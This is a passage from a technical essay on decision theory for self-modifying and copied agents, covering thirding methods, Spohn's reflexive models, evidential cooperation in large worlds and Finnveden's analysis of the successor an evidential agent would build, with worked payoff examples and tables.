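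In their formal setting, every instance has the same observations, so a policy assigns a probability to each act. The parties whose choices depend on this policy are its "dependants". A dependence function F maps the agent's policy to each dependant's policy, and the two are identical if the dependant is an exact copy. A policy is compatible with CDT if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else can't gain by acting differently at the point where it finds itself.

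They evaluate a policy in advance by conditioning on it, as EDT does. This method counts every dependence, no matter when or how it arose, so the policy it ranks highest can differ from the one a causal agent would choose beforehand.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect, and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

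F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, on each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven instances, six of them inside Theodora, and apply thirding. Three policies are then compatible with CDT: always defecting, worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability 0.88, worth about 2.19. CDT with these beliefs therefore allows both the policy that is best in advance, cooperating with probability 0.88, and the worst one available, cooperating with probability 0.36.

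This exact translation works only if the dependence function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues also show that simulations can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as one likes. In the approximate problems, some policies compatible with CDT approach the best policies of the original problem.

Their most general method, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", doesn't need simulations and applies to any dependence function that is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere. It looks at how each dependant responds to a small change in the agent's policy. Suppose the agent moves a small fraction ε of the way from its present policy towards an act a. One can then find a weight ρ and a policy τ(a) such that the dependant moves a fraction ρε of the way towards τ(a). The agent reasons as if doing a while being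 that dependant would make the dependant follow τ(a). Its credence in being dependant j is

P(j) = ρⱼNⱼ / Σ ρₖNₖ

where Nⱼ is the number of times it expects dependant j to act. Cooper and colleagues prove that every policy that is best in advance is compatible with CDT under these beliefs.

They apply this to a second version of the twins' game. A drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so if she means to cooperate with probability p, she does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that both of Theodora's awakenings cooperate is the same, so each awakening cooperates with the square root of that probability. No finite set of simulations reproduces a square root exactly. With suitable weights, Dorothea has credence 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being one of Theodora's awakenings. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is one of Theodora's awakenings,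 cooperating raises the chance that both awakenings cooperate by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain is 0.5 − 0.33, or about 0.17, so she always cooperates, which is also the best policy in advance.

The credences are partly a matter of choice, because infinitely many sets of weights fit any given problem. For instance, the predictor with 75% accuracy could always simulate the agent and then reverse the result a quarter of the time. The agent's credence in being the simulation would then be one half instead of one third, but its choice in the simulation would have half as much effect on the chance of a full box. Either way, a causal agent takes one box if the clear box holds less than $500,000. This makes the method robust, but having a choice of credences weakens the claim that the agent is working out where it probably is. If the predictor simulates nobody, no fact about the predictor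 makes one of these credences more accurate than the other. A better argument for these beliefs is that they lead to good policies, but a two-boxer will not accept that as a reason to hold them.

Ordinary evidence about one's identity causes a related difficulty. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each can look down and see which twin she is, yet their choices remain correlated. If she gives no credence to being the other twin, CDT tells her to defect. The paper's general method lets her keep some credence in being the other twin despite what she sees. Forks that have had different experiences since they split are in the same position.

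### Where the match with the best policy fails

The method fails when a tiny change in the agent's policy can abruptly change a dependant's behaviour. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent will take one box with a probability of exactly one half. The best policy in advance is to toss a fair coin, which yields $1,000,500 on average. A causal agent is willing to toss only if taking one box and taking both look equally good to it. Some credences about which instance it is might make them look equally good when the clear box holds $1,000, but the same credences would not if it held $2,000. Cooper and colleagues don't allow these credences to depend on the payoffs, so no single theory of them works for both amounts.

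They prove the stronger result that a single problem can defeat every theory of this type that meets two modest conditions. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and think that its own act makes the copy more likely to do the same. It must also give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

The method also requires the instances to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent that can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the two instances toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If their coins always land alike, the agent's box will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects its simulation to take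 neither will pay $1 for a box, because it thinks each has an even chance of holding $3. So taking neither is incompatible with CDT if the agent gives any credence to being real. Copies of a program are especially likely to have this problem because they may share a random seed.

### What a simulated agent wants

So far, the simulated instance has cared about the real agent's money as much as the real agent does. A selfish simulation might care less, since it will never spend the money. If it values the real agent's payoff at a fraction s of its own, the gain from one-boxing becomes 1,000,000qs − 1,000(1 − q), where q is the probability that the agent is the simulation. With q at one half, the agent one-boxes if s exceeds one in a thousand. In Retro Blackmail, with the other instance unmodified, it makes the commitment only if s exceeds one half. If s is zero, the agent two-boxes and declines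 the commitment however likely it is to be the simulation.

Being unsure which fork it is gives a selfish causal agent no reason to cooperate with the other fork. *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and has been copied. Each instance receives identical inputs and can send the other a million dollars. Whichever instance the agent is, the money would go to the other, so a causal agent has no reason to send it. Suppose instead that two forks play the Prisoner's Dilemma and both care only about the original's payoff. With the usual payoffs, a fork's cooperation raises the original's payoff by 2 if the fork is the copy and lowers it by 1 if the fork is the original. A causal agent then cooperates if its credence in being the copy is above one third.

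Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that what copies want determines how they should act, and that they can settle this without deciding which instance they probably are. He considers a version of Sleeping Beauty in which a fair coin produces one copy on heads and two on tails. Each copy may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If the copies serve a common cause and each pays £x, the cause loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails. The expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, so they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. Other preferences can give a different limit:

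| What each copy wants | Highest price it should pay |
|---|---|
| **Success of a common cause** | £2/3 |
| **The highest total welfare for all copies** | £2/3 |
| **The highest average welfare for all copies** | £1/2 |
| **Its own welfare, where whichever copy exists after heads counts as itself** | £1/2 |
| **Its own welfare, where only its own body counts as itself** | £2/3 |

When the copies share a goal, Armstrong's argument resembles the case for ordinary self-modification. An agent that existed before the coin toss would want its later copies to follow the best rule, and could modify itself so that they did. Armstrong holds that even if no such agent existed, the copies should act as they would if one had, because their choices, probabilities and payoffs are the same either way. A causalist could accept much of this, since an act that serves the shared goal is good for every copy.

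Selfish copies also need the principle that agents should make the same choice in any two situations with the same possible combinations of matching choices and the same payoffs. Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could object that this builds in evidential reasoning. He replies that all selfish agents, including causal ones, would benefit if everyone followed the principle, and would want to prescribe it to others.

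For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents can reach. A linking is "self-confirming" if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, if two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, so that linking is self-confirming. The belief that they will choose differently is not, because it leads both to defect. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then picks the best act given that linking.

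But a self-confirming linking need not lead to cooperation. Armstrong notes that using CDT also amounts to accepting one, in which the other agent maximises its payoff as if the two decisions were independent. He adds that causal agents would refuse to bind themselves to cooperate with others who were similarly bound, while a common ancestor would want all its descendants to do so. For selfish copies, the old dispute about whether to bind oneself before or after the copying is therefore still open. Anthropic decision theory avoids the cut-off by adopting the ancestor's preference, and Armstrong presents it as a relative of updateless and functional decision theory, not as a form of CDT.

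### The decision as a common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) proposes a way to take an earlier prediction into account without any doubt about who the agent is. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that blaming the predictor for rewarding irrationality was self-pitying. His solution starts by asking why the act and the prediction match. If neither causes the other, they should have a common cause.

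Ellery Eells had suggested in 1982 that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision state, which is the whole complex of beliefs, desires and intentions behind the act. An agent that knows its own decision state learns nothing more about the unknown factor from its act, so on Eells's model it should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision state is itself the common cause:

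| Model | What causes the prediction | What causes the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Eells** | An unknown factor | The decision state, which the unknown factor also influences |
| **Spohn** | The decision state | The decision state |

If the agent is already resolved on Monday to take one box, its resolve causes both Tuesday's prediction and Wednesday's act. This resolve causes the agent to get the million, so the agent should be resolved to take one box and then do so.

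Spohn calls a model "reflexive" if it includes the agent's decision states. Ordinary decision models contain only acts and other events, and he gives a procedure for reducing a reflexive model to an ordinary one. Removing a common cause from a causal model leaves its two effects correlated, and the smaller model represents this correlation by an arrow between them. The arrow would normally run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But CDT deletes arrows into an act when it evaluates that act, so the correlation would disappear. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He argues that the order of the two events does not matter, because the arrow stands only for their common cause and not for influence backwards in time. Maximising expected value in the smaller model then favours one-boxing.

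A two-boxer can accept the reflexive model but reject this last step. Once the agent is in front of the boxes, changing its act without changing its earlier decision state would not change the prediction. Spohn's arrow is appropriate only if the agent is choosing its decision state and the act merely carries it out.

Spohn's model remains distinct from EDT because it counts a correlation only if the decision state is the common cause. His version of the smoking lesion problem replaces the lesion with a gene, and his agent smokes. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational agent would not want to smoke, and so would not smoke.

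Spohn considers his approach most convincing in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending at midnight to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and a brain scanner checks the intention. By noon there is nothing to gain from drinking, so it seems a rational person can't sincerely intend to drink it. Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. A decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it is worth making because $10,000 outweighs the sickness.

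Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because people usually imagine that the agent first hears of the game when it is in front of the boxes. He replies that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discover this by deliberating, just as people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

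For a program that rewrites itself at 7am, the model makes the cut-off earlier but doesn't remove it. If the program had already decided before a 6am scan, its decision caused the forecast, and the correlation counts. If it first decides at 7am, the decision comes too late to cause the forecast, and whatever in the old code led to the decision corresponds to Eells's unknown factor. The model also doesn't cover a forecast based on design notes that the programmers wrote before the program could decide anything, or the choice of a distant copy that the program's decision never influenced.

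A deterministic program's code already settles what it will do, but that doesn't mean the program has already decided, just as a gene that settled whether someone would smoke would not be that person's decision. Spohn needs this distinction to keep his agent smoking in the first version of the case. Even if the old code does count as a decision, a program that discovers at 7am that its code was disposed to pay blackmailers can't go back and decide otherwise. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher's forecast from that code is then fixed, and the program still has a causal reason to turn down the commitment.

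## From 2015: the rule an evidential agent adopts

Soares and Fallenstein remark at the end of their analysis of CDT that EDT is also unstable under self-modification, for similar reasons. They don't derive the rule that an evidential agent would adopt, but their Evidential Blackmail problem shows why such an agent might want to replace EDT.

An AI system with large investments thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the system a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. The researcher explains this procedure in the message but doesn't say which case holds. If the system uses EDT, it treats paying as evidence that there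 is no scandal and refusing as evidence that there is one. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

Before any message arrives, the same agent can compare a rule of paying with a rule of refusing. Under the rule of paying, it loses $100 million if there is no scandal and $150 million if there is one, an expected loss of $100.2 million. Under the rule of refusing, it loses only the $150 million from a real scandal, an expected loss of $600,000. An evidential parent therefore adopts the rule of refusing.

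A causal parent would have this reason to refuse only if the researcher had yet to read its code. An evidential parent has it even if the researcher took the code long ago, because adopting the rule is evidence about what the researcher will predict from the old code. For the same reason, it accepts the commitment in Retro Blackmail that a causal parent turns down, provided it doesn't yet know whether the virus has been released. But an evidential parent is limited by what it has already learned. Once the message about the scandal has arrived, adopting a rule of refusing would be evidence of a scandal, so the agent keeps its old rule and pays.

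### How news removes a reason to cooperate

Learning too much can also stop evidential agents from cooperating with each other. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each send in the letter C or D without communicating. Each C pays every other player $2, and each D pays its sender $5. Everyone gets $5 if all send D and $38 if all send C. The players care only about their own money, but the organiser has picked them because they think alike about such problems.

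Suppose that sending C raises by d the probability a player assigns to each of the other 19 sending C. Sending C then brings an expected gain of $38d and gives up $5, so EDT recommends it if d is above about 0.13, which means that players can have reason to cooperate even if they are far from exact copies.

In Oesterheld's variation, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly reads a player's card and reveals that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives hardly any further evidence about the others, so the value of d falls almost to zero and the player changes the C to a D. The postal worker has told everyone the same sort of thing, so nearly everyone defects. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". News that the others had cooperated would also lead the player to defect, because cooperating would then tell the player nothing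 more about them.

A player who sees the postal worker coming can avoid the problem by committing to C beforehand, while the commitment is still evidence that the others will commit too. Oesterheld proposes a general form of this commitment, in which the agent does what would have been best given what it knew before the news arrived. That rule is updateless, so it seems an evidential parent should build an updateless successor.

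Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth are often alike enough for this reasoning to matter, since they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. The reasoning applies mainly in a universe large enough to contain many agents who reason similarly but have different goals and can never observe each other. An agent there that furthers others' goals gains evidence that they further its own. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

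Estimates of how strongly these decisions correlate are mostly guesswork. In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more sceptical and offers a model in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, there is less to gain from a bargain, because agents that share a goal have reason to serve it without one.

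### Influence without prediction

Finnveden discusses the choice of successor in a second post, *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, and reaches a different answer from Oesterheld's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), a reading list with later additions, dates both of Finnveden's posts to 2023.

Two agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating in either of two ways. Each may think that they reason alike, so that its own cooperation is evidence of the other's. Or one may expect the other to predict its choice and respond to it. Finnveden excludes the second way with a "no prediction" assumption. Apart from Bob's own choice and the effects of that choice, nothing that Bob observes may depend on what Alice does. For every such observation O, and any two acts x and y open to Alice, the assumption requires that

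P_A(O | Alice does x) = P_A(O | Alice does y)

where P_A stands for the probabilities Alice started with, her prior. Finnveden also assumes that choices are correlated only because the agents think they may be following similar algorithms.

Let x′ be the act of Bob's that corresponds to Alice's act x. Alice's *perceived influence* on Bob is how much more likely she thinks x′ is if she does x instead of y:

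d_A(B|A) = P_A(Bob does x′ | Alice does x) − P_A(Bob does x′ | Alice does y)

If Alice thinks Bob is 80% likely to cooperate when she does and 30% likely when she doesn't, her perceived influence is 0.5. It is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for somebody whose choice she already knows. If two choices match with probability m whichever act Alice picks, it is 2m − 1. The 75% match needed for cooperation with the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs therefore corresponds to a perceived influence of 0.5. Despite the word "influence", Alice need not think her act causes anything.

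### The successor game

In Finnveden's main example, Alice and Bob each choose an agent to act in their place. The two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. None of the four observes anything about the other side's choices.

Each parent can deploy one of two successors. The first always defects, which here means keeping the dollar. The second follows updateless EDT, so it chooses the act with the highest expected value under its parent's prior. Both parents are almost certain that two updateless successors would act alike. Alice follows EDT and thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind. She regards her choice of successor as no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do.

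An updateless successor of Alice's would pay. By Alice's prior, paying costs it $1 and comes with an even chance of receiving $10, for an expected gain of $4. If it kept its dollar, Bob's updateless successor would almost certainly do the same, and it would expect about nothing. Bob's updateless successor reasons in the same way and also pays. Alice can foresee all this, and her expected payoffs are:

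| Alice deploys | Bob deploys an updateless agent | Bob deploys a defector | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An updateless agent, which pays** | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| **A defector** | $10 | $0 | $5 |

Alice deploys the defector. If Bob has deployed an agent that pays, it will pay whichever successor she picks, so picking one that pays would cost her $1 and gain her nothing.

Alice and her would-be successor use the same prior and the same goals. They differ over what they condition on. The successor would compare $4 with about $0, because it treats its own act as evidence about Bob's successor. Alice compares $4 with $5, because her act of deploying a defector is no such evidence. In symbols, updateless EDT picks the act x with the highest value of

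E_A(U | successor does x)

while an evidential parent picks the rule r with the highest value of

E_A(U | parent adopts r)

These agree if the parent's choice of a rule is as much evidence about others as the successor's act would be. They differ in the successor game, which also violates a fairness assumption in the proofs of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. The assumption is that forcing an act by a rewrite is worth the same as already having that act in one's policy. For Alice, installing a defector is worth $5, but already having a policy of defection would be worth about $0.

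### When the parents' choices match

Suppose now that Alice does regard her choice as evidence about Bob's. Let h be the probability that Bob deploys a successor that pays if Alice deploys one, and let d be her perceived influence on his choice. If she deploys a defector, the probability that Bob's successor pays is h − d. A successor that pays is worth 10h − 1 to her and a defector is worth 10(h − d), so the first is better by

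10d − 1

Alice should therefore deploy a successor that pays if her influence on Bob's choice is above 0.1. If Bob is 75% likely to deploy a paying successor when she does and 25% likely when she doesn't, her successor earns $6.50 on average by paying and $2.50 by defecting. If Alice and Bob are exact copies, it earns $9 by paying and nothing by defecting.

This calculation doesn't depend on the correlation between the two *successors*. Alice could get the same $9 with a program that always pays and never reasons about anyone, if her choosing it meant that Bob would choose one too. But in the original game, Alice would want her successor to defect even if the two successors were almost perfectly correlated with each other.

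Finnveden conjectures that Son-of-EDT, the successor an evidential agent would choose, benefits agents with whom its parent was correlated when choosing it. It doesn't benefit other agents merely because it is itself correlated with them. The successor game is one worked case, but Finnveden gives no proof of the general rule and no exact algorithm for the successor to run.

### Forks made before and after the choice

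The conjecture gives Son-of-EDT a cut-off in a different place from Son-of-CDT's. A causal parent asks whether a different rewrite would change the other party's behaviour. An evidential parent asks whether adopting a rule is evidence about the other party, given what it knows at that moment. For self-regarding programs that can't observe or predict each other's choices except where stated, the two tests give these results:

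| Other party | Son-of-CDT | Son-of-EDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Fork made after the rewrite** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Fork made before the rewrite, which faces the same choice of rule** | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Fork made before the rewrite, whose final choice the parent already knew** | Defects | Defects |
| **Distant copy of the parent, which faces the same choice of rule** | Defects | Cooperates |
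| **Unrelated program that later comes to reason like the successor** | Defects | Defects |

When the program rewrites itself at 7am, a fork that split off at 6am is considering the same rewrite for the same reasons. If the program adopts a rule of cooperating, it should therefore expect the fork to adopt one too. It prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so it adopts the rule. The result is the same if an engineer restores a 6am backup at noon and lets it choose a rule in the same circumstances.

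If the program read a log at 6:59am showing what the fork was going to do in their game, the rule it adopted afterwards would not be evidence about the fork, so its successor would defect. An evidential parent, like a causal one, can therefore lose by delaying its rewrite. The evidential parent loses because it learns more about what the others have done.

A fork made at 8am inherits whichever rule the program adopted at 7am. By noon, the two forks may have seen such different things that one's choice is hardly any evidence about the other's. If they were following EDT, they might defect. Son-of-EDT still cooperates, because at 7am the parent could expect both forks to follow a rule of cooperating. Like Son-of-CDT, Son-of-EDT must also apply its rule to later rewrites.

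Suppose that different programmers write a program whose choices are no evidence about the 7am choice, but which rewrites itself at noon to reason exactly as Son-of-EDT does. From then on, each successor's choice may be excellent evidence about the other's. An EDT agent in the same position would cooperate, but Son-of-EDT does not, because its parent's calculation left out this correlation.

### Influence that runs one way

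In the cases so far, any influence between two agents was equally strong in both directions. Finnveden describes a game in which it isn't, even though nobody has made a mistake. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle facing inwards, and each may pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Alice has Carol on her right and Bob on her left. Before choosing, each player learns whether the person on their right has paid. The game starts when a randomly chosen player receives a made-up report, which is equally likely to be "paid" or "did not pay".

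Alice has good evidence about Carol's choice, so her own choice adds little. She has no evidence yet about Bob's, so her choice can still give her substantial evidence about it. Her report about Carol has a one-in-three chance of being the made-up one, which leaves her some influence on Carol, but a larger circle would make this chance arbitrarily small. Each agent therefore has substantial influence on the agent to its left and almost none on the agent to its right.

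Even so, Alice may have reason to pay Carol. Only Bob can send money to Alice, so her lack of influence on Carol is irrelevant. She needs to consider only whether her paying is evidence that Bob will pay. If her influence on Bob is above 0.1, her expected gain exceeds the $1 she pays.

A second game lets the agents choose whom to help. Each of the three has a button for each of the other two, and pressing a button costs $1 and sends that person $3. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice. Influence in the other direction is zero.

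If Alice pays Bob, whom she can influence, this is evidence that Bob pays Carol, whom *he* can influence. Alice loses $1 and gets nothing. If she pays Carol, who can influence her, this is evidence that Bob pays the person who can influence him, which is Alice. The expected value is

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The same reasoning applies all the way round:

| Agent | Can influence | Pays |
|---|---|---|
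| **Alice** | Bob | Carol |
| **Bob** | Carol | Alice |
| **Carol** | Alice | Bob |

If all three pay, each gives up $1 and receives $3. So an evidential agent helps agents that think they can influence it, because it wants the agent it can influence to do the same.

Finnveden thinks this works only if the agents form a closed circle, which may have as few as two members, or an endless line in which each agent can influence the next. If Carol believes she has no influence on anyone, she has no reason to pay Bob. Bob's paying Alice would then no longer be evidence that Carol pays him, so he stops too, and Alice loses her reason to pay Carol. Oesterheld had already argued that this kind of cooperation needs no direct reciprocity. An agent may have reason to help others who can't help it, because its choice may correlate with the choices of agents who can.

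This refines the rule for Son-of-EDT. When influence is mutual, Son-of-EDT can consider whom its parent could influence, but when influence runs one way, it should consider who could influence its parent. Finnveden infers this from the three-agent game and expects it to hold in larger games, again without a general proof.

### Which influence is worth testing

Agents are often unsure how far their choices are correlated. Finnveden adds three tests to the second game. Test *a* shows whether Alice's influence on Bob is 1 or 0, test *b* does the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and test *c* for Carol's on Alice. Each test is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, so the average influence is still 0.5. Any agent can run any test for $0.10. At the start, each agent commits to a policy that states which tests it will run and whom it will pay after every result.

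Alice does worse if she tests whether she can influence Bob before she pays anyone. Running test *a* and paying Carol only when it is positive halves her expected payment to $0.50. But the matching policy for Bob is to run test *b* and pay Alice only when that is positive. Alice then gains only if she can influence Bob *and* Bob can influence Carol, which happens a quarter of the time. Her expected receipts fall from $1.50 to $0.75, which leaves her with $0.15 after her payment and the cost of the test.

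Suppose instead that she runs test *c* and pays Carol only if Carol can influence her. Her expected payment is again $0.50. The matching policy for Bob is now to run test *a* and pay Alice only if she can influence him. If she can't, she wasn't going to affect what he did anyway. If she can, Bob's test will be positive and he will pay. Her expected receipts are therefore still $1.50:

| Alice's policy | Expected cost, including tests | Expected receipts due to her policy | Net value |
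|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay Carol without testing** | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| **Pay Carol if Alice can influence Bob** | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| **Pay Carol if Carol can influence Alice** | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| **Pay Carol if both tests are positive** | $0.45 | $0.75 | $0.30 |

The test of Carol's influence would be worth buying at any price below $0.50, because it saves Alice a $1 payment half the time. The test of Alice's own influence is not worth running even if it is free.

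Finnveden still finds this conclusion puzzling. It implies that an agent can use its first estimate of whom it can influence to decide how much it is willing to give, and never investigate further for its own sake.

He offers a market as an analogy. Alice's influence on Bob works like a desire to buy what Bob is selling, since it makes her care more about what he does. If every trader learns who most wants their goods, the goods go to those who value them most. If Alice instead learns how much she wants Bob's goods, this mainly changes everyone's bargaining power, which on average gains traders nothing and is bad for those who dislike risk. As in the circle of agents, nobody in this market can only give or only receive, because all the traders start without money and must settle their debts before they leave.

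The strange result disappears in ordinary two-party cases. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test can show whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying gains $0.50 in the first case and loses $0.70 in the second. If p is the probability of the higher figure, paying without a test is worth 0.5p − 0.7(1 − p), while testing at cost k and paying only after the higher result is worth 0.5p − k. When p is one half, paying without a test loses $0.10 on average, and testing first gains $0.25 minus the cost of the test. Both parties therefore buy the test if it costs less than $0.25. Because the influence is mutual, testing one's own influence is equivalent to testing the other's.

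Parties who disagree about p can still reach such a bargain. If Alice puts p at 0.1 and Bob puts it at 0.5, the policy is worth $0.05 to her and $0.25 to him before the cost of the test, so both gain if the test costs less than $0.05. They can also bet on their disagreement. If Alice still pays after the higher result but Bob pays after the lower one, the policy is worth $0.17 to Alice and no less to Bob than before. Finnveden regards this as an ordinary result, since agents with different priors are willing to bet against each other.

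A real test could be an inspection of Bob's design, if Alice knows which algorithms her choices correlate with but not which of them Bob runs. If she instead knows both algorithms in full but is unsure how to judge correlations between them, a test would show what she would conclude after more reflection. Her uncertainty in that case is logical or philosophical, and Finnveden expects that treating it as ordinary evidence would cause problems.

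### What the successor should ignore

Son-of-EDT can keep investigating after its parent is gone. Before Alice's successor learns a fact e, it uses the parent's influence, d_A(B|A₁), where A₁ is the parent's choice. An ordinary EDT agent that learned e would take it into account but would also consider its own next choice, A₂, instead of the parent's, so it would use d_A(B|A₂, e). The parent wants its successor to take e into account but still consider the parent's choice, which gives d_A(B|A₁, e). If influence is not mutual, the successor does the same with the other party's influence on the parent, such as Carol's, d_C(A₁|C, e).

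The successor must not use the parent's actual choice in this calculation. Given that choice, the probability that the parent helps Carol is 1 if it chose to help her and 0 if it chose not to, whatever Carol does. The difference is zero in both cases, so the successor would conclude that Carol never had any influence and would not help her. If everyone reasoned like this, nobody would help anyone. The successor must also ignore the effects of the parent's choice, because they can reveal the choice just as surely.

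Other evidence doesn't have this effect. Under the no-prediction assumption, Finnveden proves that learning any fact that is neither the parent's choice nor an effect of it leaves Carol's influence unchanged on average. Let e be the result of a test that can be true (T) or false (F). The probability that Alice helps, given Carol's act, is an average of the probabilities for e = T and e = F, weighted by how likely each result is given that act. By the no-prediction assumption, Carol's act is no evidence about the result, so the weights are the same whether she does x or y. Subtracting one average from the other gives

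d_C(A|C) = P_C(e=T) × d_C(A|C, e=T) + P_C(e=F) × d_C(A|C, e=F)

With Finnveden's test *c*, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5 as before. If e is Alice's own choice, the proof's step about the weights fails, because Carol does treat her own act as evidence about what Alice will choose.

The result shows that such evidence won't lead the successor to neglect Carol systematically. The successor will help her more in some cases and less in others. Finnveden guesses from this that the successor should be allowed to use all such evidence. It is only a guess because an unchanged average doesn't guarantee that every test is worth having.

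### Agents that cannot bind their successors

Even an EDT agent that can't rewrite itself has a kind of successor in its later self, which will have more information. The later self will act on its own correlations, whatever the earlier self would have preferred. Finnveden calls such agents "updateful" and thinks they have two main reasons to avoid information.

News can change whom the agent is correlated with. Like Oesterheld's player after meeting the postal worker, the later agent may stop helping those the earlier one had a bargain with. It may also start helping agents the earlier one had no reason to help.

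The other problem is that the agent may learn too much about its own bargaining position. Suppose that either Alice or Bob will come to power, each with a 50% chance, and that whoever does can give up $1 to give the other $3. If their policies are certain to match, a policy of giving has an expected value of $1 for each of them beforehand. Once Alice learns that she is in power, giving costs her $1 and brings her nothing, so an updateful Alice keeps the money. The case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, and she would do better to commit to giving before she finds out. Finnveden doesn't expect this problem to be especially hard but knows of no neat algorithm that solves it.

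These difficulties also limit which tests an updateful agent will run. Today, Alice wants to help those who can influence today's choice, but tomorrow she will help those who can influence tomorrow's. If a test would show only that Carol can influence today's choice, Alice has no reason to run it, because she won't act on the result tomorrow. If it would show only that Carol can influence tomorrow's choice, Alice today doesn't want her later self to act on it. She has reason to run the test if it bears on both choices. It can also be worthwhile if different agents with the same values can influence today's choice and tomorrow's.

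### When agents can predict each other

Most of these results depend on the no-prediction assumption, and the successor game changes without it. Suppose each successor can see what the other side has deployed, and Bob's updateless agent sends money only to a successor that will pay it. Alice's defector now receives nothing. A successor that pays only others like itself earns $9 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of $4.50. Alice therefore deploys this successor, even if her choice is no evidence about which successor Bob will pick. A causal parent would do the same, because her choice affects what Bob's agent sees.

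An agent that faces a predictor can also have reason to test its own influence. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is equally likely to be 99% accurate or to be guessing at random. Always taking one box yields $745,000 on average. An EDT agent that first learns which kind of predictor it faces can take one box if the predictor is accurate and both if it is guessing. This policy yields $745,500 on average, so the agent should pay up to $500 for the information. Finnveden mentions Newcomb's problem as a case where one probably does care whether the predictor is accurate.

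Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections & FAQ*, similarly contrast ECL with "acausal trade", in which agents that can't communicate make bargains by modelling each other. In acausal trade, an agent usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating, but in ECL it doesn't, and learning a lot about the partner seems to be harmful. They suspect the two cases involve learning different kinds of things but say they can't yet explain the difference clearly.

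They also note that races to commit first, like the one Dai feared, seem to make little sense for ECL alone, because under the no-prediction assumption no rival can foresee a commitment and give way to it. Agents that can model each other may again have an incentive to commit first. An evidential parent then has to weigh both how its rivals will respond to the rule it adopts and what adopting that rule indicates about parents like itself.

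## 2021 to 2026: can the cut-off be justified?

Causal and evidential parents both build successors that ignore some of their correlations with copies and predictors. Each parent can derive its limit from its own theory, yet critics regard both limits as arbitrary. A principled cut-off should pass three tests. It should follow from the theory the parent already holds. It should not depend on facts that seem irrelevant to the choice, such as the hour of the rewrite. And it should not leave the agent open to exploitation. None of these rules clearly passes all three:

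| Rule | Does it follow from the parent's theory? | Is it independent of the hour of the rewrite? | Does it protect against exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Son-of-CDT** | Yes, if the parent is causal | No | No, because it pays blackmailers who rely on old snapshots |
| **Son-of-EDT** | Yes, if the parent is evidential and Finnveden's conjecture is right | No, because the parent learns more as time passes | Only partly, because a blackmailer can send news before the rewrite |
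| **UDT, with no cut-off** | Only if the parent already reasons in this way | Yes | Only partly, because a poor prior can commit it to losing bargains |

### A limit with a date in it

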